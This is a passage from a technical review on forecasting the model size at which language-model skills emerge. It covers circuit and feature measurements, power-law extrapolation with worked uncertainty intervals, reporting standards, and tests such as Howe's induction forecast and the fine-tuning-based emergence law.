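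Different models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came early, followed by changing case, changing word forms, translation and finally harder reasoning. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders averaged 0.81 (1 would mean identical orders). It ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, and the lowest value was between the smallest and largest models, which also came from different families. Forecasts from small models to large ones also span a large difference in size.

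The agreement depended on an absolute threshold. When the researchers counted a skill as having appeared once a model reached a certain share of its own best score, the average correlation fell to between 0.50 and 0.53. As in circuit searches, a weak model can pass a relative threshold while still performing the task poorly.

In 54 of 76 cases, the ability to do a composite task appeared no earlier than either of its component skills. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in three before both. All three involved finding a first letter. The separate test of that skill used whole sentences, while the composite tasks used single words, so the component test may have been harder than the step it was meant to represent. Models may also bypass the components. The paper cites work that found both step-by-step and direct processing in composite tasks.

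The researchers then predicted the learning curves of 26 composite tasks without using the models' scores on them. They summarised each model's internal activity on a task as a list of numbers, called a function vector, and assumed that tasks with similar vectors have similar learning curves. For each composite task, they combined the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with more similar vectors. The average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84 across models.

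R² is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it can be high when the shape is right even if the predicted accuracy is too high or too low. When the researchers predicted from simple tasks alone, R² stayed fairly high in most models, but the typical error in accuracy rose from 7–20 percentage points to 19–32. With errors that large, the predicted point where a curve crosses a threshold could be far from the actual one. Knowing the components was therefore much less useful than knowing how other composite tasks had developed.

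The method can't yet forecast a skill that a model lacks. The researchers computed function vectors only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so a model that always fails a task has no vector for it. The predictions also used the other tasks' scores from the same training run, and they estimated when a model learns a task during that run, not the model size at which a skill appears.

A model can also have the components of a skill without having the skill. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Alibaba's Qwen-3 models sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". The model has to work out the number before it writes the verb. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters almost always chose "are", the model with 4 billion scored just below chance on "is", and models from 8 billion upwards made no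 mistakes. The small models could do the subtraction, because they gave the right number even after the researchers supplied the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog", but they lacked a connection between the number and the verb.

Adding up the sizes of the component circuits would underestimate the required size because it leaves out the connection between them. It would overestimate the size if the components overlap or if the model computes the answer directly. Component skills are more useful for predicting which skills will appear first than for predicting a circuit's size.

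### Features that form before the skill works

Hanna and Ameisen also looked for the missing connection inside the models. They define "latent planning" as a model internally representing a later word, where this representation both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the text before it. In their main task, models continued sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an". "Accountant" takes "an", so a model has to select the noun before it writes the article.

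Five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, were tested on 458 sentences that called for either "a" or "an". All five usually got "a" right, but "a" is the more common answer. On sentences that needed "an", the two smallest models always chose "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters got some of these right, and only the model with 14 billion was consistently right, choosing "an" in more than 80% of them.

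Hanna and Ameisen studied the mechanism with transcoders, which are separate networks trained to reproduce each MLP's output from a small number of active features. In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated other features that favoured "an". The researchers classed a feature as a planning feature if it was active just before the article and either favoured the planned word or responded mainly to texts that contained it.

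When the researchers set the planning features to zero on sentences that a model got right, the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied the features' activity by five on sentences that it got wrong, the probability rose sharply. This worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters as well as in the largest. Boosting the same number of randomly chosen features did not help. The effect was much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so the planning features work partly through later features and not just by favouring "an" directly.

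The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters therefore contain a partly formed version of the mechanism. They had many active planning features when they correctly chose "an" and far fewer when they failed. The model with 14 billion parameters had many active in both cases, while the two smallest had very few in either. So the middle models seem to fail at least partly because they don't reliably activate the planning features. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the connections to later features may also be incomplete, but they did not test this.

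The results were weaker on other tasks. When models had to choose between "el" and "la" in Spanish, recall of "la" improved with size but never exceeded 60%. The researchers found few planning features, and changing them had little effect. Counting features can therefore miss the cause of the improvement.

The researchers gave the five models 985 first lines to complete as rhyming couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another, the two largest models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words leading up to the rhyme did not suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did, so there was little sign that the models had prepared for it. In a test on ordinary prose, the researchers boosted features for a particular word. Even in the largest model, only about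 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the preceding text to fit it.

The study describes how planning develops across model sizes but makes no numerical forecast. Its feature counts are the closest evidence here to an allocated size for a skill that a model doesn't reliably have. On the "an" task, though, they give little advance warning, because planning features become common at 4 billion parameters, the same size at which the models start getting some answers right. Tracking accuracy alone would have revealed the change at the same point.

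Researchers could also measure the smallest boost that makes each model succeed, plot it against model size, and estimate the size at which the multiplier falls to one, meaning that the model needs no boost. Hanna and Ameisen used only a fivefold boost on this task, so their results don't provide such a curve. Fine-tuning can also bring out a skill early, and *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses it to forecast emergence without measuring circuits.

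### Hidden progress and missing parts

Features are more useful for forecasting if they form while performance is still flat. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found cases of this in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*. They trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, such as binary addition and searching a graph. On six of them, the best loss at each compute budget barely improved over a wide range of budgets, then dropped abruptly.

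To look for progress while the loss was flat, Naidu and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a given quantity from a model's internal activity. When the task was addition, for example, they looked for the carry, the digit passed from one column to the next. The probes detected the carry and several other intermediate results before the loss dropped. The researchers call these early results quiet features.

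Removing the carry from a model that had mastered 16-bit addition raised its loss from almost zero to 0.03, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The finished model therefore uses the carry, but this doesn't show that the early version of the feature grew into the one used later. Many quiet features became harder to detect after the drop in loss. The models may have replaced them with another representation, though the researchers did not test this. If the models did replace them, counting the early features would measure something that the finished circuit does not contain.

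Features also did not always form in the order in which the algorithm uses them. Some appeared at the same time as features they should depend on. Naidu and colleagues trained the probes on one model size per task, so their results show features forming as training compute increases, not as models grow.

Probes can also find information that a model doesn't use. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the model's activity at the end of the prompt. The probes did well on Llama-3 8B, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 in most layers. But when the researchers replaced that activity with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal, every model they tested switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases. A feature should therefore count as part of a circuit only if changing it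 changes the output.

Even a correct count may not show how close a model is to having a skill. *The Kinetics of Training* argues that some circuits give almost no benefit until every part is in place. In tests of seven capabilities in three sizes of Pythia, removing one part left a median of 17% of the capability. If each part contributed separately, 50% to 83% should have remained. This result partly follows from the method, because the paper counts something as a part only if removing it destroys the capability.

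A separate experiment avoids that problem. It used small transformers trained on an artificial task with a known number of parts, and compared circuits that still lacked three parts. A five-part circuit that already had two parts took only 1.19 to 1.37 times as long to complete as a three-part circuit that had none. The number of missing parts mattered much more than the total. For such circuits, a forecaster needs to know how many parts are missing, and can work that out from a count of existing features only if the size of the finished circuit is known.

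The planning features in Qwen-3 seem to behave differently. Several push towards the same word, and strengthening them improves the result. Counting features is more informative for a circuit like this than for one that needs every part. Researchers should therefore test which kind of circuit they have before they fit a trend. They could remove increasing numbers of features from a model that has the skill and see whether its score falls gradually or all at once.

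### Which measurements give a usable size

Researchers can best estimate the model size a skill requires by measuring easier versions of the skill. If all the versions share a circuit, researchers can apply the same absolute threshold to each one and extend the resulting curve to the version they want to forecast. They can check for a shared circuit among the versions that small models can do, but not in the version that small models can't do yet. The estimate is therefore most credible for a skill only slightly harder than those already measured, such as adding numbers one digit longer.

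Counting partly formed features is the best way to estimate the allocated size, because researchers can do it in models that still fail on most examples. But Hanna and Ameisen's transcoders have 163,840 features for each MLP, so a model with more layers has more features to count. Researchers also need to know which features to look for. Hanna and Ameisen could study a model that had the skill, but a forecaster would have to identify the features from an easier version of the task or from the model's occasional successes.

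The rule that a skill appears when allocated size reaches required size needs both sizes in the same units. A count of planning features can't be compared with a count of edges between attention heads. One way to measure both sizes would be to study addition in a single model family and count the features that carry digits between columns. The sums each model gets right would show how many of these features each extra digit requires, and the sums it gets wrong would show how many it has available. Sun's results suggest keeping the two addends in each sum equal in length, so that the harder sums are more likely to use the same circuit as the easier ones.

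## Fitting the trend and calculating a forecast

Once researchers have measured a skill's allocated size in several small models, and have estimated its required size in the same units, they can fit a curve to the allocated sizes and find where it reaches the required size. The simplest suitable curve is a power law,

*s*(*N*) = *s*₀(*N*/*N*₀)^*b*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *N*₀ is a reference model size, *s*₀ is the allocated size at *N*₀, and *b* is the slope of the trend on logarithmic axes. The resource model predicts a slope of about 1/3 and the quantization model a slope of 0. If the required size is *s*\*, the forecast emergence scale is

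*N*\* = *N*₀(*s*\*/*s*₀)^(1/*b*).

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the circuit for a skill has 12, 18, 29, 45 and 53 units in models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Fitting a straight line by least squares to the logarithms of unit count and parameter count gives a slope of about 0.5, so the circuit roughly doubles in size each time the parameter count quadruples. If the skill requires 120 units, the line reaches that size at about 7 billion parameters, about five times the size of the largest model measured.

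Modest changes to the inputs change this forecast substantially. If the curve still passes through the point at 1.4 billion parameters, the forecast rises to about 11 billion with a slope of 0.4 and falls to about 5.5 billion with a slope of 0.6. Raising the required size by half, to 180 units, increases *N*\* by a factor of about 2.3, to about 16 billion.

### How errors grow

If the trend has slope *b*, an error of a factor *r* in the required size becomes an error of a factor *r*^(1/*b*) in the forecast. A slope of 1/2 squares this factor and a slope of 1/3 cubes it. At a slope of 0.1, a 20% error in the required size changes the forecast about sixfold.

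The same thing happens with measured trends. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) fitted power laws to the error rates of models that reason by generating images, using models with 7.6 to 130 million parameters, and then tested the fits on a model with 458 million. On one task the larger model's error rate was 8% above the prediction, which is a good result for a forecast of performance. But the exponent was only 0.34, so a forecast of the model size needed to reach a given error rate would have been off by about 25%.

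Errors in the slope matter more the further the forecast extends. If the slope is 10% too high, the forecast is 14% too low when the true size is five times the reference size, and 34% too low when it is 100 times the reference size. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the same effect in forecasts of loss, where uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast with the logarithm of the distance from the measured models.

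A flat trend (*b* = 0) gives no forecast, because the allocated size stays at *s*₀ and never reaches a larger required size. If *b* is negative, the curve reaches the required size only in models smaller than the ones measured, which lack the skill.

### An interval for the model size

On logarithmic axes, the forecast is a ratio:

ln *N*\* = (ln *s*\* − intercept) / *b*.

Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains that such a ratio could be arbitrarily large when its uncertain denominator could be close to zero. The standard solution is Fieller's method, which gives an interval containing every model size at which the fitted line, given its uncertainty, could pass through the required value.

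The table applies this method to the invented example, on the assumption that the power law is correct, the required size is known exactly, and the errors in the five circuit sizes are independent, with a known standard deviation on the logarithmic scale.

| Typical error in each circuit size | 95% range for the slope | 95% range for *N*\* |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.1 | 0.42 to 0.57 | 4.7 to 13 billion |
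| Factor of 1.2 | 0.35 to 0.64 | 3.5 to 26 billion |
| Factor of 1.5 | 0.18 to 0.82 | 2 billion to 1.7 trillion |
| Factor of 2 | −0.05 to 1.04 | 1.2 billion upwards, with no upper limit |

For comparison, a single step in ACDC's tolerance changed the circuit sizes of Bayat Makou and colleagues by a factor of two to three.

An interval without an upper limit is the correct result when the data can't rule out a flat trend. A common shortcut, the delta method, treats the ratio as approximately linear and always gives finite limits. With a typical error of a factor of 2, it would put the upper limit at about 235 billion parameters, which the measurements don't justify. Franz cites a theorem that if a method always gives finite intervals, those intervals can contain the true ratio far less often than their stated confidence level. Publishing a forecast only when its interval is finite causes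 the same problem, because the published intervals are then a biased selection.

The ranges in the table are optimistic in two respects. First, researchers may not know the typical error and have to estimate it from the scatter of the five points around the line. Fitting the line's slope and intercept leaves only three degrees of freedom, so this estimate is very uncertain. Allowing for that uncertainty widens the interval for a typical error of 1.2 from 3.5–26 billion to 2.5–110 billion.

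Second, the interval describes the trend, but the next model may lie above or below it. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that the spread of refitted curves therefore understates the uncertainty of a new prediction. If the factor of 1.2 comes from real differences between models rather than measurement error, the interval for a single new model is 2.7–33 billion, even when researchers know the factor exactly. The paper recommends setting the interval's width by conformal prediction, using the errors of earlier predictions made along the axis of extrapolation. A 95% interval of this kind needs at least 19 earlier errors. Five models of one skill are too few, so researchers would have to combine errors from many skills.

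### Repeating the measurements

The typical error has at least two sources. The measured size of a circuit depends on the test inputs and the search, and researchers can estimate this effect by repeating the search in one model. The circuit itself also varies between models of the same size, which researchers can estimate by repeating the training run.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) drew 100 new sets of test inputs from the original set, with replacement, and ran the full circuit search on each. They found that small changes in the inputs or settings produced very different circuits, and they recommend that researchers report this variation routinely. A forecaster would follow the same procedure and record the size of each circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates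 activate different circuits in the same model. Researchers should therefore run the search on each template separately, or keep the mixture of templates constant, so that they don't mistake a change in the mixture for a change in circuit size.

Searching one trained model many times cannot replace repeating the training. Suppose that searches and training runs each cause a typical error of a factor of 1.2. Averaging ten searches of one trained model leaves an error of a factor of 1.21, because all ten share the peculiarities of that model. Splitting the ten searches evenly among five separately trained models reduces the error to a factor of 1.10. The repeated Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues used stop at 410 million parameters, so the larger sizes would need new training runs.

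Bootstrap methods turn this variation into an interval by refitting the curve to many altered versions of the data. Resampling the five points themselves works badly because some samples contain only one model size, which leaves the slope undefined. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) instead keeps every point and randomly reverses the sign of each residual, the gap between a point and the curve. It uses 4,000 samples, but five points allow only 32 different patterns of signs.

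Residuals also don't directly measure variation between training runs. *M3* (2026), which describes a model of financial-market activity, used 20 measurements from five model sizes and four amounts of data. Its 90% interval for one exponent was 0.28 to 0.49, and the paper notes that this excludes run-to-run variation because the researchers trained each configuration only once. If the slope of a circuit trend had the same interval, a circuit twice as large could correspond to a model anywhere from 4 to 12 times as large.

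A better bootstrap for circuits would follow the way researchers collected the data:

1. At each model size, draw training runs with replacement.
2. For each run drawn, draw from its repeated circuit searches.
3. Draw a required size from its own range of estimates.
4. Fit the curve, solve for *N*\*, and record "never" if the curve does not reach the required size.

After several thousand repetitions, the interval is the middle 95% of the results, with "never" counted as larger than any number. Discarding the "never" results would hide the possibility that the skill does not appear. In the invented example with a typical error of a factor of 2, about 4% of the fitted lines would be flat or falling. Because a 95% interval leaves only 2.5% of results above its upper limit, this interval would have no upper limit, which agrees with Fieller's method.

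### Errors that a whole family shares

Models in one family usually share training data, a tokenizer and a general design, and researchers search them for circuits with the same method. Some errors therefore affect all five points, and repeating the measurements within the family will not reveal them.

An error that multiplies every allocated size by the same factor leaves the slope unchanged. If it multiplies the required size by that factor too, the forecast is also unchanged, because the formula uses only the ratio of the two sizes. But if the error affects only the allocated sizes, it can change the forecast substantially. In the invented example, allocated sizes that are all 1.5 times too large would make the forecast 2.3 times too small, even though the points would still lie on a line.

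Errors that grow with the model are worse because they change the slope. On the copying task, EAP-IG's edge counts grew faster with model size than ACDC's, which added about 0.4 to the slope. That difference alone would make a circuit of constant size appear to follow a trend similar to the one in the invented example. Researchers can detect such an error by comparing search methods, but not by repeating one method.

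Changing the sufficiency threshold can rescale the whole trend or change its exponent. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) works out the conditions for each effect in a similar measurement, the number of items a model can handle before its recall falls below a chosen level. If recall falls off in the same way in every model, a stricter level multiplies all the capacities by the same factor and leaves the exponent unchanged. The exponent can change if the fall-off becomes steeper or gentler with model size, or if some models no longer reach the stricter level and drop out of the fit. Both conditions seem likely to matter for circuits, because small models often fail an absolute threshold. A forecaster should fit the trend at several thresholds, using the same models each time.

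### Choosing the curve

The power law is an assumption, so the table below shows it alongside two other curves fitted to the invented data. One is a power law plus a constant five units that every model uses. The other levels off at 110 units and has the formula 110/(1 + (1.7 billion/*N*)^0.675).

| | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B | 1.4B | Reaches 120 units at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented measurements | 12 | 18 | 29 | 45 | 53 | |
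| Power law | 12.0 | 18.1 | 28.9 | 45.0 | 53.1 | 7.2 billion |
| Power law plus five units | 12.4 | 17.5 | 27.8 | 45.2 | 54.8 | 5.2 billion |
| Levelling off at 110 | 11.4 | 18.6 | 30.5 | 45.3 | 51.4 | Never |

All three curves stay within about 5% of every measurement. The power law fits best, but only because the invented measurements are unrealistically precise. With errors of 10% or 20%, five points would not be enough to choose between the curves. A broken curve, whose slope changes at some model size, is even harder to rule out because the change may occur beyond the measured range. If the slope halved above 1.4 billion parameters, the forecast would rise to about 37 billion parameters.

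Five points are also too few for the usual statistical comparisons. A common one, AICc, scores each curve by how well it fits, with a penalty for each adjustable constant and an extra correction for small samples. The correction divides by *n* − *k* − 1, where *n* is the number of points and *k* is the number of constants, including the size of the errors. For a curve with three constants and an unknown error size, *k* is 4, so with five points the correction would divide by zero. Broken power laws have five to seven constants, according to *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which fitted a straight line instead because it had only three model sizes. A curve with five constants can pass through almost any five points, leaving no points to test it with.

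More points make it possible to test the power law properly, and it can fail. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) fitted loss against the amount of training text at eight sizes. In one case the power law explained 96.5% of the variation, but a simpler logarithmic curve had a clearly better AICc. When the researchers left out each size in turn and predicted its loss from the others, at most two of the eight predictions in representative cases came within two standard deviations. A high share of explained variation is therefore poor evidence that a curve will extrapolate.

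*Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) estimates the threshold for a reasoning skill from very little data. The researchers tested models with 8, 12 and 13 billion active parameters (those used for each token) and added one result from earlier literature for a 70-billion-parameter model. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these points, which put the threshold at about 50 billion parameters. They had no measurements between 13 and 70 billion, and they call the estimate "highly speculative".

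Forecasts can differ widely even when they use the same formula and fit the data almost equally well. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examines this problem in the usual scaling law, where loss falls towards a floor as a power of model size, data or compute. A higher floor with a steeper fall can match the measured points almost as well as a lower floor with a gentler one. On artificial data, two fits with errors within 1% of the best possible differed by a factor of 75 in the compute they predicted for the same loss, at 300 times the measured range. On four published sets of real models, fits at least as good as the one a standard procedure returned differed by factors of 14 to 146. Mlodozeniec and Frei developed an algorithm that finds the range of predictions from all nearly optimal fits, and they argue that forecasters should consider the whole range. A circuit trend with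 an added constant has the same kind of ambiguity.

To combine several curves, a forecaster can give each one a weight, use the bootstrap to estimate each curve's probability that the skill has appeared by a given model size, and take the weighted average of those probabilities. The predicted sizes themselves can't be averaged, because they are 5.2 billion, 7.2 billion and "never". If the levelling curve has a weight of one quarter and never reaches the required size, the probability that the skill ever appears cannot exceed 75%. With only five points, the weights will come mainly from theory and judgement, so the forecaster should state them and show how the forecast changes with other weights.

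### Which points to include and how to count parameters

Points at the ends of the range affect an extrapolation most. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of this effect for straight-line fits on logarithmic axes. In the invented example, raising the measurement at 410 million parameters by 20% lowers the forecast from 7.2 billion to 6.6 billion. The same increase at 1.4 billion lowers it to 5.4 billion, and at 70 million raises it to 9.2 billion. The smallest model therefore strongly affects the forecast, even though it may perform the skill so badly that its circuit size means little.

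The subject–verb agreement circuits in Pythia show how much the selection can matter. The published edge counts for all five models give a slope of 0.68, which the rough correction for differences in tolerance lowers to 0.37. The three middle models, which had the same tolerance, give 0.23. If a skill needed twice as many edges as the reference model has, these slopes would imply a model 2.8, 6.4 or 20 times as large, respectively.

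Researchers fitting scaling laws for loss have had similar problems. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers and refitted scaling laws to three sets of models. Leaving out their larger models greatly changed the predicted best ratio of training data to parameters. The results also depended on the learning rate, the use of mid-training checkpoints, and the starting values of the fitting algorithm. Li and colleagues advise against the common practice of taking logarithms before fitting, because it exaggerates errors in small values. The practice seems defensible for circuit sizes, since search settings tend to change the size by a factor rather than by a fixed number of units, but researchers should check that the scatter is proportional to circuit size.

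The forecast also depends on how model size is defined. Embedding tables, which convert between tokens and vectors, hold most of the parameters in a very small model but only a small share in a large one. Excluding them, Pythia-70m has about 19 million parameters and Pythia-1.4b has 1.2 billion. If the invented models had the same proportions as Pythia, excluding embeddings would lower the slope to 0.36 and raise the forecast from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters. Evidence from scaling laws for loss is mixed on how much this choice matters. In one of the data sets that Li and colleagues refitted, excluding embeddings changed the law substantially, but Lourie and colleagues found that six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws.

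Lourie and colleagues attribute many failures of small-scale forecasts to poor tuning of training settings, such as the learning rate. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on larger ones, up to 268 million. They found no scaling law when they used the best of 4 settings at each size, but an accurate one when they used the best of 256. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. Nobody has tested whether poor tuning also distorts circuit sizes, but if it does, it will affect the small end of the trend most. Lourie and colleagues also expect a few widely separated model sizes to be more informative than many close together. If they are right, the models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters in the invented example add less than two models further apart would.

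### What a complete forecast must report

Among the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, only 28 described how they fitted their curves and 19 supplied the code for their analysis. A forecast from circuits involves more choices than a scaling law for loss, so readers need at least:

- the score and cut-off that define the skill's appearance, and the share of training runs that must pass;
- the model family, training data and range of sizes to which the forecast applies, and the way of counting parameters;
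- every allocated size, including any that the researchers left out of the fit, with the number of training runs and searches behind it;
- the required size, its uncertainty, and whether the researchers measured it directly or extrapolated it from easier versions of the skill;
- the curves they tried, the fitting method, and the weight given to each curve;
- the slope with its interval, and whether that interval includes zero;
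- the median forecast, an interval for a new model, and the probability that the skill does not appear at any size in the stated range;
- the forecast after leaving out each model size in turn, and after changing the sufficiency threshold;
- the errors that the interval leaves out, especially those the whole family may share.

Researchers should publish all of this before anyone tests the larger models, so that they can't adjust the choices to fit the result.

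## Testing a forecast against larger models

Researchers can test a forecast without waiting for new models. In a backtest, they fit the forecast on the smaller models of an existing family, then score it on the larger ones. No published study appears to have done this with circuit sizes. The closest scored test uses a circuit to predict when a skill appears during training. Several studies have forecast across model sizes, but they used only the models' behaviour.

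### What researchers have tried

The general idea is several years old. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) studied grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it memorised its training examples. It suggested that measuring a mechanism, even one researchers only partly understand, might help predict emergent behaviour in large models.

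Later work provides parts of such a forecast. Tigges and colleagues conclude that circuits in small models can be informative about larger ones, but neither they nor Bayat Makou and colleagues used the circuit sizes they measured to predict anything.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) comes closer to linking a circuit's required size to emergence. It describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve only with a minimum number of layers, which depends on the task's difficulty. This known minimum applies however researchers score the task, so it sets a lower limit on the scale at which the skill can emerge. A model with enough layers may still fail to learn the task.

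The survey by Barez and colleagues, from November 2026, describes one area where researchers forecast across model sizes, using small or partly trained models to predict whether a large model will memorise a particular passage of its training text. These forecasts rely on the models' outputs, not their circuits.

### Predicting induction during training

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when small transformers would learn induction, the skill of continuing a repeated sequence. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, a model with this skill predicts "B". The usual mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head adds information to each position about the token just before it. In the later layer, an induction head uses this information to attend to the position after the earlier "A" and copies the "B"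 there. Without the previous-token head, the induction head can't locate that position, so the previous-token head is a precursor of the skill.

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this dependence. Researchers built the previous-token step directly into the attention calculation. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned it sooner.

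Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seed. The training text was an artificial language in which each token determines the probabilities of the next, and some stretches repeat. An alarm went off when a first-layer head's previous-token score reached 0.10. Howe counted the skill as present when the copy advantage, a measure of how much repetition helps the model predict, reached 2 nats in two consecutive evaluations. A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms, and a gain of 2 nats makes the correct token about seven times as probable.

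The models learned induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The alarms came in almost the same order across runs, with a rank correlation of 0.977, and the median alarm came 975 steps before the skill, or about 15% of the run. As a baseline, Howe used the level of training loss that, in hindsight, best signalled emergence. It also had a rank correlation of 0.977, but its median warning came only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already happening. Howe had planned to compare the two methods by rank correlation alone, which would have shown no advantage for the circuit measurement.

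Howe used 15 of the runs to calibrate a forecast interval, which ran from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm and had a nominal coverage of 90%. The interval contained the true emergence time in all 15 of the other runs. A 300-step interval is useful when emergence times are spread over 1,750 steps. However, 15 successes out of 15 are still compatible with a true coverage as low as 82%.

Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn induction, and none of them set off the alarm. Ten were trained on a language without repetition, and five had only one layer.

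Howe then fixed the rule, recorded it in a public repository, and trained new models to test it:

- With wider models and less repetition in the text, the interval contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs.
- With a new language of the same kind, it did so in 9 of 10.
- Six more models that could not learn induction, three in each test, caused no false alarms.

These results depended on using languages in which looking at the previous token helped only when text repeated. Howe therefore designed a language where the previous token also helps to predict ordinary text, so that a previous-token head improves a model's predictions even if the model can't learn induction. The alarm went off for all 10 models that were trained on this language and unable to learn induction.

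Howe solved this by requiring two signals at the same evaluation: the previous-token score and a small early rise in copying. Neither was reliable alone. In the original 30 runs, the early rise in copying had almost no correlation with the time of emergence. Together, the two signals gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked models. In 10 other models that did learn induction, they predicted the order of emergence perfectly, with a median warning of 1,900 steps. Howe had chosen this combination before training the models.

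Forecasts from circuit size carry the same risk. A component that several tasks share may grow because of tasks other than the one being forecast, which would wrongly suggest that a model is close to gaining the skill.

The fixed delay of 975 steps was also specific to the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size, the gap between alarm and skill more than doubled. Across 80 runs with varied settings and languages, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to emergence, with a median of 0.843 and a range of 0.739 to 0.898. Because Howe noticed this only after seeing the data, Howe ran a third test with a new learning rate. The revised rule predicted that the skill would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, and it was right in all five runs. But it is much less precise than the original rule. For an alarm at 5,500 steps, it gives an interval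 almost 1,400 steps wide, about four-fifths of the spread among the first 30 runs.

In saved checkpoints of the public Pythia and OLMo models, the previous-token head also formed before induction. The five Pythia models that Howe examined all acquired induction at the same point, so there were no differences in timing to predict.

The study is the best available example of how to score a forecast from a circuit, but it covers only one skill with a well-known precursor, in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. Howe kept the record of the predictions in a personal repository rather than with an independent body. The combined rule produced no false alarms on 33 models that could not learn induction, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

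Most importantly for the proposed forecast, Howe predicted a moment in training, not a model size. A forecast across sizes would need a precursor that forms in noticeably smaller models than the skill does. There is no reason to expect the fraction of 0.843 to carry over from training time to model size, but if it did, the precursor would first appear in a model 84% as large as the one that gains the skill. Neighbouring models in most families differ in size by much more than that, so the precursor and the skill would usually first appear in the same model, giving no warning.

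### Behavioural forecasts that a circuit method must beat

Circuit searches take a lot of work and compute, so they are worth using for forecasts only if they improve on methods that need just the models' outputs. Researchers have tested several of these output-based methods on stronger models.

**Fine-tuning.** In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues use the fact that fine-tuning, or further training on examples of one task, makes a skill appear in weaker models. The more examples they use, the weaker the model can be. They measure a model's scale by its pretraining loss *L*, and describe performance as

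performance = *B* + *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0).

Performance stays at *B* until the loss falls below *E*, the point of emergence, and then rises in a straight line. The point of emergence depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^*α* + *C*.

Snell and colleagues fit all the constants together, using models fine-tuned on different numbers of examples. They then set *D* to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

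They fitted this "emergence law" on checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The tasks were MMLU, school mathematics problems, common-sense questions and judgements of whether sentences are grammatical. The 3-billion-parameter model scored at or near chance on all of them. Every forecast came within 0.1 nats of the true point of emergence.

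To find out how far ahead the method works, Snell and colleagues repeated the fit without the later checkpoints. For MMLU, the forecasts still succeeded when the first model to show the skill had used 4.3 times as much compute as the best model in the fit. The figure was 3.9 times for mathematics, 2.3 times for grammar and 1.9 times for common sense. The mathematics result is a little uncertain, because one forecast failed between two that succeeded. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still give the method's reach as four times the compute.

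An error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large error in model size. For APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, Snell and colleagues forecast that emergence would come 0.15 nats beyond the largest LLaMA 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters. They convert this to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, 0.1 nats therefore corresponds to a two- to threefold difference in model size. Nobody can check this forecast without training a larger model on the same data.

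Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning shifts the point of emergence. It might speed up the formation of a mechanism or bring out one that the model already has. Researchers could investigate this by measuring circuits before and after fine-tuning. Combining fine-tuning with circuit measurements might also work better than using either method alone.

**Very small success rates.** Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, look for successes that are too rare for an ordinary test to detect. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers from a model until one is correct, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If the first correct answer comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000. If the loss per token falls as a power of model size *N*, as in the exact-match formula in the background section, the success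 rate is

exp(−*cN*^−*α*),

where *c* and *α* are constants. A graph of log(−log(success rate)) against log *N* is a straight line, which researchers can extend to larger models.

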